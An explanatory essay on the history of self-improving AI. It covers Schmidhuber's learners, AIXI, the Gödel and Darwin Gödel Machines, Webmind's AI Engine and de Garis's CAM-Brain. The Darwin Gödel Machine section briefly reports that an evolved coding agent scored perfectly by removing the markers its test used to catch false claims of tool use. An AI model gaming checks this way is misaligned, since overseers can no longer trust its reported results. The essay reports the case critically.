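In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learners that didn't need anyone to judge their changes to themselves. Each learner's program included instructions for changing that program. Before each change, the learner saved the old version, the time and the total reward so far. At later checkpoints, it compared the average reward per step since each surviving change. If the averages didn't rise from each change to the next, the learner undid the most recent change and checked again.

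For example, suppose a learner earns 10 points in its first 100 steps and then makes change A. It earns 20 points in the next 100 steps, makes change B, and earns 15 in the 100 after that. At step 300 it has these averages:

| Period | Points | Steps | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 45 | 300 | 0.150 |
| Since change A | 35 | 200 | 0.175 |
| Since change B | 15 | 100 | 0.150 |

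The learner undoes B and keeps A. It was doing better after B than at the start, but A had already achieved more. Time spent making changes also counts, so the learner can keep a change because it leads to better changes. In small simulated worlds such as mazes, learners using the method became much faster at reaching their goals.

Claiming credit wouldn't have helped H59 under this method, because the reward came from outside the learner's program. But the method only shows that rewards rose after a change, and luck or something else in the environment might have caused the rise.

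### AIXI: a perfect agent that nobody can run

In April 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described an agent, now called AIXI, that would learn to act as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. It chooses its action at step k by this formula:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

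- At each step the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. The last step it plans for is m, so the square brackets hold its total reward from now on.
- Each q is a program that might be producing everything the agent sees, and U is the computer that runs it. The last sum includes only programs that fit what has happened so far and the future being considered.
- The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. A 10-bit explanation counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
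- "Max" picks the best action at a step, and the sum after it adds up the possible responses according to their weights. "Arg max" means that the agent takes the action that gives the highest result.

Nobody can run this formula, because it involves infinitely many programs. Some never finish, and no general method can identify all of those. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter described AIXI as more of a definition than an algorithm.

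Hutter also designed a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301, so this version was no more practical. Neither version improves itself. AIXI is already the best possible agent by his definition, and its formula never changes.

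### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber described a machine that could start with an ordinary program and rewrite any part of it. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and its goal. Part of its program searches for proofs about possible rewrites of that code. When it finds a proof that making a certain rewrite now would serve the goal better than continuing to search, the machine makes it. The rewrite may replace the proof searcher itself. Schmidhuber called such a rewrite "globally optimal" because the proof already accounts for the possibility of finding something better later.

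This guarantee depends on the axioms. If they describe the world wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful. The machine also ignores any improvement it can't prove, even one that works well in practice. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber claimed that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans won't find one either. That is true only if humans also have to prove that a rewrite is useful, and programmers routinely keep changes because tests suggest that they work.

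A self-improving program has to find possible changes and decide which to keep. Understanding mainly helps with finding them. The seed AI was supposed to understand the purpose of a piece of code and work out a better way to achieve it, but it would still need to check that its idea worked. A proof can provide that check, but it doesn't help find changes to try. The Gödel machine has to search for a program and a proof together, and for all but small programs there are far too many combinations to try blindly. Plain search, as in Schmidhuber's earlier learners, needs neither a theory nor a proof, but it spends most of its time on bad changes.

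### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Large language models offered another source of changes. These neural networks are trained on enormous amounts of text, including program code, and can suggest plausible edits. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) combined such a model with testing instead of proof. The system it describes improves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the software that lets it read files, edit them and run programs.

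The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks some of them as parents, and each parent edits its own software to produce a child. The system tests the children on programming problems, discards those that no longer work and adds the rest to the archive. It keeps weaker agents too, because a poor design may lead to a good one several generations later.

On SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The researchers also tried a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so better agents couldn't contribute to later changes. It did worse than the full system, which suggests that some improvements helped produce others. They could do so because the agents were tested on programming,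 the same skill they needed to edit themselves.

The agents gained better editing tools and ways to compare several attempts at a solution, but the language model that supplied most of their intelligence never changed. They couldn't make it smarter or alter the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive.

Keeping that procedure fixed didn't prevent cheating. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims. H59 had used much the same kind of trick more than forty years earlier.

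*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by how well all their descendants do, since an agent that programs well may still produce poor successors. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other later systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Lenat had tried to let Eurisko edit its control code in the same way.

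## What did Webmind and other general-AI start-ups build?

Webmind Inc., a New York software company, planned to build a general intelligence and then teach it to rewrite itself, unlike Eurisko, which rewrote its own rules without having anything like general intelligence. The company had 130 employees at its peak. When it ran out of money in April 2001, its program, the Webmind AI Engine, had over 750,000 lines of code and could not yet hold a conversation.

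The fullest account comes from the engine's chief designer, Ben Goertzel, a former professor of mathematics, psychology and computer science. Goertzel (2001) told the company's story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a week after the company closed. He was then phoning possible investors for money to finish the engine, so he had a reason to describe it as nearly done. But he also admitted many mistakes, which makes his account more useful than the company's publicity.

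### A market predictor to pay for a mind

Goertzel met Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, online in late 1996, after she came across his article about the global brain. He thought a program able to read the internet and add to it could help turn the whole network into a mind. They and four others founded Intelligenesis Corporation, which they incorporated in August 1997 and later renamed Webmind Inc.

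Pazer's family supplied the first money in early 1998, enough for a few months. The founders knew they might not finish a thinking machine in that time, so they decided to earn money from parts of it. As an analyst, Pazer had seen separate groups of colleagues study price charts and read the news. She wanted software that did both, which Goertzel told her was easy compared with human-level intelligence.

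In *WebMind*, the company's undated white paper, Goertzel reported the system's first tests on daily prices. The tests measured how often it correctly predicted whether a market would go up or down, and what it would have earned in a year of simulated trading.

| Market | Correct, prices only | Correct, with news | Profit, prices only | Profit, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
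| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

These results are hard to believe. Suppose the Dow moves by 1 per cent a day. A trader who gets the direction right nine times out of ten gains 0.8 per cent a day on average, before costs. Reinvesting those gains over 250 trading days would turn each dollar into more than seven. It seems more likely that the developers had adjusted the system until it fitted the past prices they tested it on.

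A trade-press report by John Rogers, apparently from 1998, repeated the company's claim that its technology had raised profits by 300 to over 1,100 per cent. The white paper gives increases of only 54 per cent for cocoa and 170 per cent for the Dow, so the claim either leaves out the weaker results or comes from different tests. Goertzel found it "close to impossible" to convince investors that a prediction system worked, and setting up even a small fund that used it took years.

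Meanwhile the company survived on luck and the internet boom. A *Wall Street Journal* column brought in money from wealthy readers, a friend made a large loan, and a Chicago venture capital firm invested in early 1999. More than once, the money arrived a couple of hours before the pay cheques went out. In April 1999, Intelligenesis (1999) announced Andy Siciliano, a former senior executive of Swiss Bank Corporation, as its new chief executive. He also invested and brought in his friends. The company then had more than 50 staff and promised version 1.0 of Webmind by the end of the year.

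Much of Webmind's growth was in Brazil. In 1998 Goertzel had hired Cassio Pennachin, a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte who had offered to work for a month without pay. Pennachin was so good at designing software and managing people that his office eventually grew to 60 staff. *Digital Intuition*, a book-length description of the engine by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, puts the AI development group at about 45 people in March 2001: 30 in Brazil, 14 in New York and one in Melbourne.

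### Nodes, links and wanderers

Goertzel's psynet model describes a mind as a population of small agents that find patterns in one another and create new agents. In 1994 he tried letting such a population organise itself, but the program did little except use up the computer's memory. For the AI Engine he kept the idea of a population but built in far more structure, and he chose Java, a programming language well suited to software spread across many machines.

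Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, described four main kinds of agent:

- A node stands for something the engine knows about, such as a word, a document, a series of prices, a concept or a procedure. There were about 100 types.
- A link records a relationship, such as that two nodes are similar or that one is a kind of the other. There were about a dozen types.
- A stimulus carries attention from one node to others.
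- A wanderer moves around among the nodes and builds new links.

Nodes and links make up a semantic network, the kind of structure Yudkowsky blamed for much of AI's trouble with common sense. Webmind's version was unusually changeable. Its links typically had a strength, which measured how strongly the relationship held, and a confidence, which measured how reliable that strength was. If the engine had processed text about thousands of books, half of them novels, the link from "book" to "novel" might have a strength of 0.5 and a confidence close to 1. If it had processed text about only two books, one of them a novel, the strength would be the same but the confidence would be much lower.

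Every mental process worked on the same network. One process, loosely modelled on nerve cells, spread activation along the links to find rough associations, which the reasoning process used to choose which nodes to compare. Other processes made new concepts by splitting or combining old ones, and the reasoning process then evaluated the results. Much of the reasoning came from Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee. He had spent about a decade on his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which draws uncertain conclusions when it has too little knowledge and time.

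Goertzel wanted a single shared memory because he thought the best way to build one ability alone is often a poor way to build it as part of a mind. A language program that keeps its own store of meanings can't use what a reasoning program has just worked out. In Webmind, a link added by one part of the system was immediately available to all the others.

Millions of nodes competed for the same processors, so the engine gave each node an importance based on its activation and on how useful it had recently been to spend time on it. Important nodes got more computing time and passed some of their importance to their neighbours. By 2001 the designers also wanted to keep most of the network in a large, inactive database. A separate process would move relevant nodes into the "attentional focus", where every kind of thinking could work on them. Goertzel and colleagues had concluded that about 80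 per cent of mental processes didn't need that much freedom and could run in faster, specialised programs.

### One sentence on its way through the engine

When the engine reads "John gives the book to Mary" (Goertzel's example), the language module makes a node for the text and links it to nodes for the words. It then parses the sentence using grammatical information that linguists compiled. The company first hoped the engine would learn language just by finding patterns in text, but this did not work well enough.

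Goertzel showed how the result might look in KNOW, the formal language that corresponded most closely to the engine's nodes and links. It has three links, each with a strength of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. The first records the giving and joins John and Mary to a node called "book1", which stands for the particular book. The second records that book1 is a book, and the third that John is its author. The sentence doesn't imply that John wrote the book, so the engine would have to get that information from another source.

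The new nodes go into short-term memory, and activation spreads from book1 to "book" and on to whatever the engine associates with books. A wanderer might visit John and then Peter, who also gave away a book he had written, and build a link marking the two men as similar. If the engine has stored the fact that people can read books, the reasoning process can conclude that Mary can read book1. Another process might combine the giving and the authorship into a new node for people who give away books they have written. If no process uses this node, it loses importance and drops out of active memory.

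Now a user asks who has the book. The engine makes a node for the question and sends out agents to connect it to other nodes. Activation spreads, and after a while the engine returns the most active relevant nodes as its answer. These should include both Mary and John, because both have links to book1. To choose correctly, the engine needs a rule that someone who gives something away no longer has it.

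A programmer could enter that fact by hand, and the company planned to have people write common-sense facts in KNOW. Goertzel saw this only as a supplement to experience. He wanted the engine to connect words with things it had perceived or done itself, such as "two" with the two people logged on to it.

From about 2000 his team therefore concentrated on "Baby Webmind", a version that people would teach as they would a child. It had a chat window, buttons for reward and punishment, and a small world of files and directories where it could carry out several dozen operations. Its main goal was to be happy, and it would become happier when its users were happy, when it discovered something interesting, or when somebody pressed the reward button.

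Goertzel expected Baby Webmind to understand a sentence about moving house by analogy with moving a file from one directory to another. It might learn about giving in the same way, if its teachers moved the file rather than copying it. The company built the interface, but Goertzel acknowledged that this kind of language learning did not work yet. The engine could store the sentence about John and Mary long before it had any experience of giving.

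### How the engine was supposed to revise itself

The engine stored its procedures as "schemas", small programs made of nodes and links. Because schemas were part of the network, the engine could reason about them and breed new ones. To create new schemas, it would first find an important goal that it often failed to reach in a certain situation. It would use reasoning to estimate how well its existing schemas served that goal, and build new ones from parts that had helped with similar goals. Then it would cross the most effective schemas and make random changes to the results.

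Schema learning used an evolutionary algorithm, with reasoning to narrow down which random variants the engine tested. Even so, it needed far more computing power than anything else in the design. Goertzel planned to spread the work over thousands or even millions of ordinary computers through a companion system called Webworld.

Goertzel saw self-modification as a special case of this problem, because the AI Engine was itself "just a big procedure". Version 1.0 would only adjust its own settings. Version 2.0, which the company had scheduled for December 2003, would be able to analyse and improve its source code.

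Version 2.0 would first have to learn about programming. Its builders planned to use another company's software to turn Java code into a map of the states a program can be in and how it moves between them. They would also give the engine Mizar, a large collection of mathematics written in a formal language, and hoped to add knowledge about algorithms. The engine would practise on simple programs and start working on its own code only once it was a competent software engineer. Goertzel expected it to reach superhuman intelligence a few years after that.

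Goertzel thought Yudkowsky wanted to use self-modification earlier, to produce the first fairly intelligent AI, and he could see no good way to do that. By his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky had come closer to Goertzel's order, in which self-modification came later.

Goertzel's experience also suggested that the later stage would be difficult. His team didn't have enough computing power for the engine to learn even small procedures for handling files and conversations. The engine would have to become much better at learning procedures before it could do anything useful with its own 750,000 lines of code.

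### What was running in 2001

Webmind rebuilt its engine repeatedly. The first Java version, begun in 1997, found connections between the news and the financial markets, but it was hard to run across several machines and had too few agents to be clever. In late summer 1998 the designers divided the system into modules for functions such as reasoning, language and evolutionary learning. By mid-1999 the core software could no longer support the modules, so Pennachin's team led a rewrite of it that lasted into 2000.

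At the start of 2001 the company finished version 0.5, the first to combine all the modules. It held millions of nodes and billions of links and ran on many machines at once, but much of the design had still not been tried.

| Part of the design | State in spring 2001 |
|---|---|
| Shared network spread over many machines | Running |
| Separate modules | Running; programmers had tested and tuned some of them one at a time |
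| Lists of related words and concepts for use in products | The engine was producing them |
| All the mental processes working together on realistic problems | Code mostly written, but too slow for full testing |
| Learning the meaning of words through experience | Interface built; the learning did not work yet |
| Conversation in simple English | Planned for 2002 |
| Understanding and improving its own source code | Planned for December 2003 |

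Version 0.5 was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it seriously. At 300 times too slow, a one-hour lesson would take twelve and a half days.

The engine also had hundreds of numerical settings that affected one another, such as how speculative its reasoning should be. With 200 settings and only two values to try for each, there are 2^200, or about 10^60, combinations. The programmers partly avoided this problem by tuning each module alone and using those values as a starting point for the whole system. In the cases they tried, the values were usually at least acceptable when the modules ran together. A fuller search still required many slow experiments.

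A Brazilian engineer had just rewritten the engine's main thinking processes in about 5,000 lines of C, which usually runs faster than Java, and Goertzel had hopes for the new version. Most of the Java code would remain, because it did necessary work such as communicating between machines.

Goertzel and colleagues estimated that they had written 85 to 90 per cent of the code for "real AI". A few weeks later Goertzel called the machine three-quarters finished. He compared his team to engineers who run out of money just before fitting the nose cone on the first space rocket. Rocket engineers can calculate the thrust they need and test an engine on the ground, but nobody could calculate whether Webmind would think once its last module was in place. Nobody therefore knew how much of the code needed for real AI the team had written.

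The designers were confident because they could go through any psychology textbook and explain how the engine would handle every aspect of the mind in it. This shows that the design covered those aspects, but not that the parts would work. Yudkowsky's first draft had the same weakness. Goertzel's central claim was that intelligence would emerge when the modules worked together, but version 0.5 was too slow to test this properly.

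### Products without the engine

Webmind's developers repeatedly found that they could sell something simpler than the AI Engine. The Market Predictor at first used the engine's way of analysing text, but the developers soon extracted only the few processes it needed. An early attempt to pick out worthwhile messages from financial discussion boards failed because the predictor chose messages that helped forecast prices. A hundred posts insulting Microsoft, for example, might help predict its share price, but nobody would want to read them.

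That attempt led to the Webmind Classification System, which sorted documents by topic or attitude. One customer, NetCurrents, used it to report whether the day's internet messages about a company were positive or negative. Goertzel claimed that the system was 98 per cent accurate and competing products 40 to 60 per cent, though he didn't describe the test. The system relied mainly on fairly standard learning methods, with some code from the AI Engine. Webmind also had a search product and a system that recommended goods to online shoppers.

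The engine's one contribution that customers could use was data on how words and concepts were related, which Goertzel compared to a very good thesaurus. The search and classification products used an exported copy of this data to index documents, while the slow engine itself stayed at Webmind. Good sales would therefore have shown that Webmind could make useful text software, but not that the company was close to general intelligence.

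### Why did Webmind fail?

The immediate cause of Webmind's closure was a lack of money. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest, and eight months of negotiation followed. In a statement announcing that bankruptcy was extremely likely, Webmind said the investor had withdrawn a multimillion-dollar payment while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer. Siciliano's contacts put together another round of funding, but much of it fell through after the press reported a minor scandal about one of the investors. By then many of the internet companies that might have bought Webmind's products were laying off staff. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. The Brazilian engineers, who knew little about the financial trouble, learned from a short email that it was their last day.

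This explains the timing well, but not why a large team had no thinking machine to show investors after three years. Goertzel said that the lost investment would have kept the company alive but conceded that it would not have secured its long-term future.

Commercial distraction seems a weaker explanation. Goertzel said that research can't be run like a business, and he wished he had raised enough money in 1998 for five years of work. But when he listed his mistakes, he mostly complained that the company had been too slow to turn the engine's code into products and bad at marketing the ones it had. Some employees outside the AI group resented the money spent on the engine. About 45 people were still developing the engine in the last full month, so work on products had not left it short of staff.

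The slow software did much more damage to the research. It was slow partly because of the theory. The designers had wanted nodes and links general enough for any kind of thought, and this flexibility slowed every process, though it was rarely needed. A faster engine would have let them begin teaching it. It might then have learned to converse, or they might have found that something else was missing.

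There is good reason to suspect the second outcome. Goertzel admitted that the psynet model "didn't tell you exactly how to build a thinking machine". His team first expected intelligence to come from a population of general agents, then decided that it needed specialised modules. Next they gave the engine ready-made grammar, then concluded that people would have to teach it like a baby. Each change was a sensible response to a real problem. But the team had already believed that "real intelligence was just around the corner" in 1999, before the rewrite and Baby Webmind, and believed it again at the end of 2000, so their confidence in April 2001 is poor evidence.

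Goertzel reported that at least two of his colleagues were leaving to build their own thinking machines because they found the AI Engine too complicated. One of them expected the work to take three months.

The company closed for lack of money, and its software was too slow to test the theory fairly. The company's announced dates were unrealistic in any case. Its bankruptcy statement gave mid-2002 as the scheduled completion date for an engine with "true human-level intelligence", and *Digital Intuition* gave autumn 2002 for version 1.0. To meet either date, a program that nobody had yet begun to teach in earnest would have had to mature in about a year and a half.

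A few dozen engineers, most of them in Brazil, kept working without pay. In June, Goertzel was seeking investors for a new company that would use Webmind's technology to analyse gene and protein data (Goertzel 2001, *Cognitive Bioscience*). He reused many of the engine's ideas in two later projects, Novamente and OpenCog.

### Cycorp, Ai and Adaptive A.I.

Goertzel could find few serious competitors in 2001. The best-known candidate was Cycorp, which ran Douglas Lenat's Cyc project. Its staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, aiming to cover everything a ten-year-old knows, and intelligence was supposed to come from that knowledge. Unlike Eurisko, Cyc was not meant to become intelligent by modifying itself.

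Goertzel thought that Cyc had begun as an attempt at real AI and had given up. He saw in it a large database and an ordinary reasoning program, but no research aimed at an independent, creative mind. He was a competitor, so he was hardly neutral, and his own plan to have people write facts in KNOW borrowed a little of Cyc's method. He did recognise that slow progress towards AI didn't excuse Webmind's failure, because the Cyc project had kept going since 1984 without producing a thinking machine. Cycorp hoped that other firms would build Cyc into their own software, and it could be useful to them without having a mind.

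Artificial Intelligence Enterprises, or Ai, was a small Israeli company developing Hal, a program meant to converse like a young child. Jason Hutchens, a former colleague of Goertzel's at the University of Western Australia, ran its engineering. Ai expected a program to learn to understand and produce language from statistical patterns, with much less built-in reasoning than Webmind had. Such learning changes the numbers a program uses to choose its words, but doesn't require the program to understand or edit its own code.

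Goertzel and colleagues called Ai perhaps their closest competitor. They thought it could become a serious threat if it had more engineers and a wider range of expertise, though it would still be three to five years behind them. They had failed to teach their own engine language from text alone, which probably made Ai's method look less promising.

Peter Voss, an independent AI theorist, founded Adaptive A.I. in 2001. Goertzel liked his ideas and repeated his explanation of why so few people were building general AI. Voss estimated that 80 per cent of AI researchers didn't want to work on general intelligence, that journals and funding bodies pushed 80 per cent of the rest into other work, and that 80 per cent of those remaining started from wrong ideas. That left 8 of every 1,000 researchers, and Voss thought nearly all of them lacked the resources to carry out their plans.

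The percentages were not measurements, but they support the case for starting a company. A private firm doesn't depend on journals or research grants, and it can raise money from people who like the idea. Webmind operated this way, and for three years it had far more staff than most people with such plans could hope for. When it closed, no one yet knew whether it was among the eight with the right ideas.

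## How did Hugo de Garis try to evolve an artificial brain, and why did he predict a war?

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who had moved into AI from theoretical physics, wanted to evolve the modules of an artificial brain rather than design them by hand, as Goertzel's team did with Webmind. People would decide what each module should do, and a genetic algorithm would find a neural network that did it. He led this work, the CAM-Brain project, at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, from 1993 until February 2000, and then moved to Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels. While trying to build the brain, he warned that research like his could lead to a war that killed billions of people.

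The project grew out of de Garis's doctoral work, in which he evolved a neural network that made simulated stick legs walk, then others that made a four-legged creature called Lizzy walk, turn, peck at food and mate. Each added network slowed the simulation on his Macintosh, and *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) puts the practical limit at about a dozen networks. In 1992 he heard about field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that a user can rewire by loading a string of bits. Genetic algorithms evolve strings of bits, so he realised that they could also evolve circuits at electronic speed.

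### From a string of bits to a network

De Garis decided to grow his networks inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together at each tick of a clock. Rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. His first rules were far too complicated for a chip. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis reported writing 11,000 of them by hand for a flat grid, and he expected to need about 150,000 for a three-dimensional one. In 1996 his group switched to a much simpler scheme called CoDi, short for "collect and distribute".

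A CoDi module is a cube of 13,824 cells, 24 along each side. A string of 91,008 bits, its "chromosome", controls what grows inside. Some of the bits determine where neurons go. Each neuron then turns the blank cells next to it into pieces of axon, which carry signals away from a neuron, or dendrite, which carry signals towards one. Those cells extend the branches into their own blank neighbours in directions set by other bits, and after a few hundred ticks the branches have filled the cube.

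Then the signals start, and at each tick a cell either sends a pulse or doesn't. Where an axon has run into a dendrite, the pulse crosses over and travels to the dendrite's neuron. The neuron adds 1 to a small counter or subtracts 1, depending on which face the pulse arrives at. When the count passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter resets to zero.

The length of the chromosome fits this description. Six growth bits for each of the 13,824 cells make 82,944 bits. The other 8,064 provide seven bits for each of the 1,152 places where a neuron can go. One bit sets whether there is a neuron there, and the other six set whether pulses add or subtract at each of its six faces.

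To test fitness, De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, started with "exclusive or", in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit on all four combinations of inputs for 64 ticks each and gave it a point for every correct output, so a perfect score was 256. They bred from the highest scorers, and after about 20 generations of 15 circuits the best one scored 240. It lost 15 points because signals took seven or eight ticks to get through the cube, and one more because of a stray pulse.

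The CAM-Brain Machine did all this in hardware. Its 72 FPGAs held one cube and updated every cell at once. When a module scored well enough, the machine would store it in memory, and engineers would specify which of its outputs went to which other modules. To run the finished brain, the chips would load one module, run it for 96 ticks, save its output and load the next, cycling through the modules repeatedly.

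### Were the machine's figures right?

The designers planned to run the clock at up to 11 million ticks a second. With 13,824 cells, that gives 152 billion cell updates a second, usually rounded to 150 billion. By November 1999 the top clock speed was 9.47 million ticks a second, which gives 131 billion updates a second.

De Garis usually said that the machine could evolve a module in about a second. That is right for a short run, such as 100 circuits bred for 100 generations with 1,000 ticks per test, which needs 138 billion updates. But his group also described runs with up to 60,000 tests, which need 829 billion updates and would take about six seconds. After seeing the machine work, he said "a few seconds".

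The totals for neurons are harder to reconcile because they count different things.

| Date | Neurons | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 billion | The goal for 2001 |
| 1997 | 10 million | Circuits the group said it had already created |
| December 1998 | 37.7 million | Planned capacity: 32,768 modules × 1,152 |
| November 1999 | 74.5 million | Revised capacity: 64,640 modules × 1,152 |

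*The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001* (de Garis, 1995) set the goal of a billion neurons. In 1997 de Garis still expected to reach it by 2001. The announcement of his talk *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* gives the figure of 10 million neurons but no function for any of them. It also describes modules of roughly 100 neurons and plans a kitten's brain of 10,000 modules, which would total only about a million neurons. By 1999 his website, as quoted by a reader on Slashdot, gave a maximum of 75 million.

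De Garis's publicity gave rounded figures of 64,000 modules and 1,000 neurons per module, which multiply to 64 million neurons. *CoDi Technique* (Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues, 1999) gives a more exact figure of 74.5 million, about 7 per cent of the original goal. This figure is a measure of capacity, since it assumes a neuron in every possible place in every module and a memory full of evolved modules.

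The capacity had doubled in a year, although both versions of the machine had 72 chips and 1.18 gigabytes of memory for modules. The later version would cycle through twice as many modules, so it could update each only about 147 times a second, down from roughly 300. The group first thought that controlling a robot would take between 500 and 2,000 updates a second but later accepted far fewer, so this might still have been fast enough.

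### What the modules learned

Almost all the published results came from software simulations run before the group had the machine. De Garis and colleagues evolved a timer that stays silent for 30 ticks, fires for 20, then stops. When they added a second burst, the best circuit scored 95.7 per cent. They also evolved a module with a switch that turned its output down, and another module that responded strongly to one repeating pattern of pulses and weakly to a different one.

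De Garis's group was proudest of a motion detector. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had won a Nobel Prize for finding cells in a cat's brain that respond to lines with a particular orientation and movement. The group's module received signals from a 12-by-12 grid. Over 90 ticks, it fired 35 more times when a line moved down the grid than when the same number of points lit up at random, so it could tell a moving line from noise. The test didn't include lines moving in other directions, so it doesn't show whether the module responded selectively, as Hubel and Wiesel's cells did.

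Buller and colleagues got a stronger result by evolving a one-bit memory. Four pulses in a row on one input switched it on, and four on another switched it off. It got all 32 test cases right, and these were cases the genetic algorithm had not used. It also worked with three pulses instead of four.

Longer tasks were harder. De Garis and Korkin showed a module that followed an arbitrary curve fairly well for a while and then deviated from it. They proposed assigning each stretch of time to a different module, which would require even more modules and a way to switch between them.

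Buller and colleagues expected critics to ask why anyone should prefer a one-bit memory to the neural networks of the day, which could read handwriting and steer cars. They answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had also compared badly with a train. But the Wrights' aeroplane flew, while Buller and colleagues had built working parts but no brain. Their main argument was that people could keep adding modules almost without limit.

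### The kitten that never ran

The brain was supposed to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors, a camera and microphones. De Garis chose a kitten because anybody could see whether it behaved intelligently, and because he hoped press coverage would help fund the project after 2001.

Leitl (1997), in *FYI:COMP:de Garis*, reported that de Garis expected the machine by that summer, but Michael Korkin's company, Genobyte, did not build it until 1999. Research use began that December, two months before de Garis left ATR. He and Korkin then estimated that 16 people could fill the brain with 64,000 modules in two years if they needed half an hour to think up each module's function and test. That comes to 1,000 hours of work a year for each person, but it does not include time for connecting the modules or diagnosing the kitten's failures.

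The project fell far short of that at Starlab. Broderick (2002) reposted de Garis's account in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. Starlab bought a machine for half a million dollars, and it arrived in the summer of 2000. The old building had poor air conditioning, and the power often failed when somebody switched the machine on. The machine worked properly after a move to a larger building, but by then Starlab's chief executive was in dispute with its designer and had not paid him in full. The designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001 while de Garis was away at conferences, still hoping for a loan to settle the bill.

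This is one side of a bitter quarrel, and de Garis blamed both of the other men. His account of the research is more reliable, because he had every reason to report success but didn't claim that anyone had joined the evolved modules into a brain. There is no sign that anyone did. He said he saw the machine running for only about a month, and he called evolving modules in seconds "breath taking". In 2002 he thought the four machines in existence were probably gathering dust, apart perhaps from the designer's own. *Handcrafting pulsed neural networks for the CAM-brain machine*, a conference paper by Eeckhaut and Van Campenhout (2003), suggests by its title that some researchers had gone back to making the networks by hand.

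### Who designs the whole brain?

The kitten never ran because of money problems and bad wiring, but the method also had a deeper problem, which a working machine would have exposed sooner. To evolve a module, an engineer has to know what output it should give for each input. This is easy for a timer, but a kitten has to decide things like whether to chase a ball or hide from a visitor. Before evolving that behavior, the engineer must divide the decision into modules and specify the right signals between them, which is most of the design work.

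Goertzel made much the same criticism in his profile *Hugo de Garis*, written while de Garis was at Starlab. He admired the machine but thought its fitness tests were artificial. Learning to deal with other minds, for example, doesn't consist of producing one correct output for each input.

De Garis and colleagues recognised part of the problem. They called designing the kitten's brain the project's greatest remaining research challenge, and expected human creativity to become the bottleneck once evolution took only seconds. They planned to begin with about ten modules and work up to hundreds and then thousands. Starting small was sensible, but modules that work alone may not work together. The group thought signals might have to pass through 20 or more modules in a row. If each module responded correctly 97 per cent of the time and none could correct another's mistakes, a chain of 20 would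 be right only 54 per cent of the time.

The best argument for the project is that evolution produced real brains without understanding them. But natural selection tests whole animals, so nobody has to specify what each group of brain cells should do, whereas CAM-Brain tested the parts one at a time. Testing the whole brain would have lost the benefit of the machine's speed. If engineers watched the kitten for one minute per test, 60,000 tests would take about six weeks, and that many tests would probably be far too few for a chromosome 5.9 billion bits long.

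Even for a single module, testing motion control on the real robot would have been "hopelessly slow", so de Garis and colleagues planned to use commercial simulation software. They conceded that this partly defeated the purpose of building fast hardware, and hoped that only a small share of the modules would need simulation.

CAM-Brain wasn't a seed AI either. None of its modules represented the brain's design, and the genetic algorithm that improved them stayed the same however good they became. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is weak self-improvement. The engineers didn't understand the evolved circuits. De Garis saw this as an advantage, because a genetic algorithm needs only a score, so it can build things too complex for anyone to design. He and his colleagues called the results "superior engineering, but inferior science".

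The group at first assumed that modules wouldn't learn from experience once they were in the brain. It later thought some might learn by keeping pulses circulating in a loop as a kind of memory. It proposed evolving a module that would learn to respond to a bell after the bell had been paired with food. Even if this had worked, the module would have changed its behaviour without being able to inspect or redesign its own circuit.

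### The argument for an artilect war

De Garis didn't think his machine was close to human intelligence. He told Goertzel that "real AI" was decades away because nobody knew how the brain stores a memory or what an idea is. But he expected brain scanning and molecular-scale circuits to solve that problem eventually. The result would be the artilect, short for "artificial intellect", a machine with godlike abilities.

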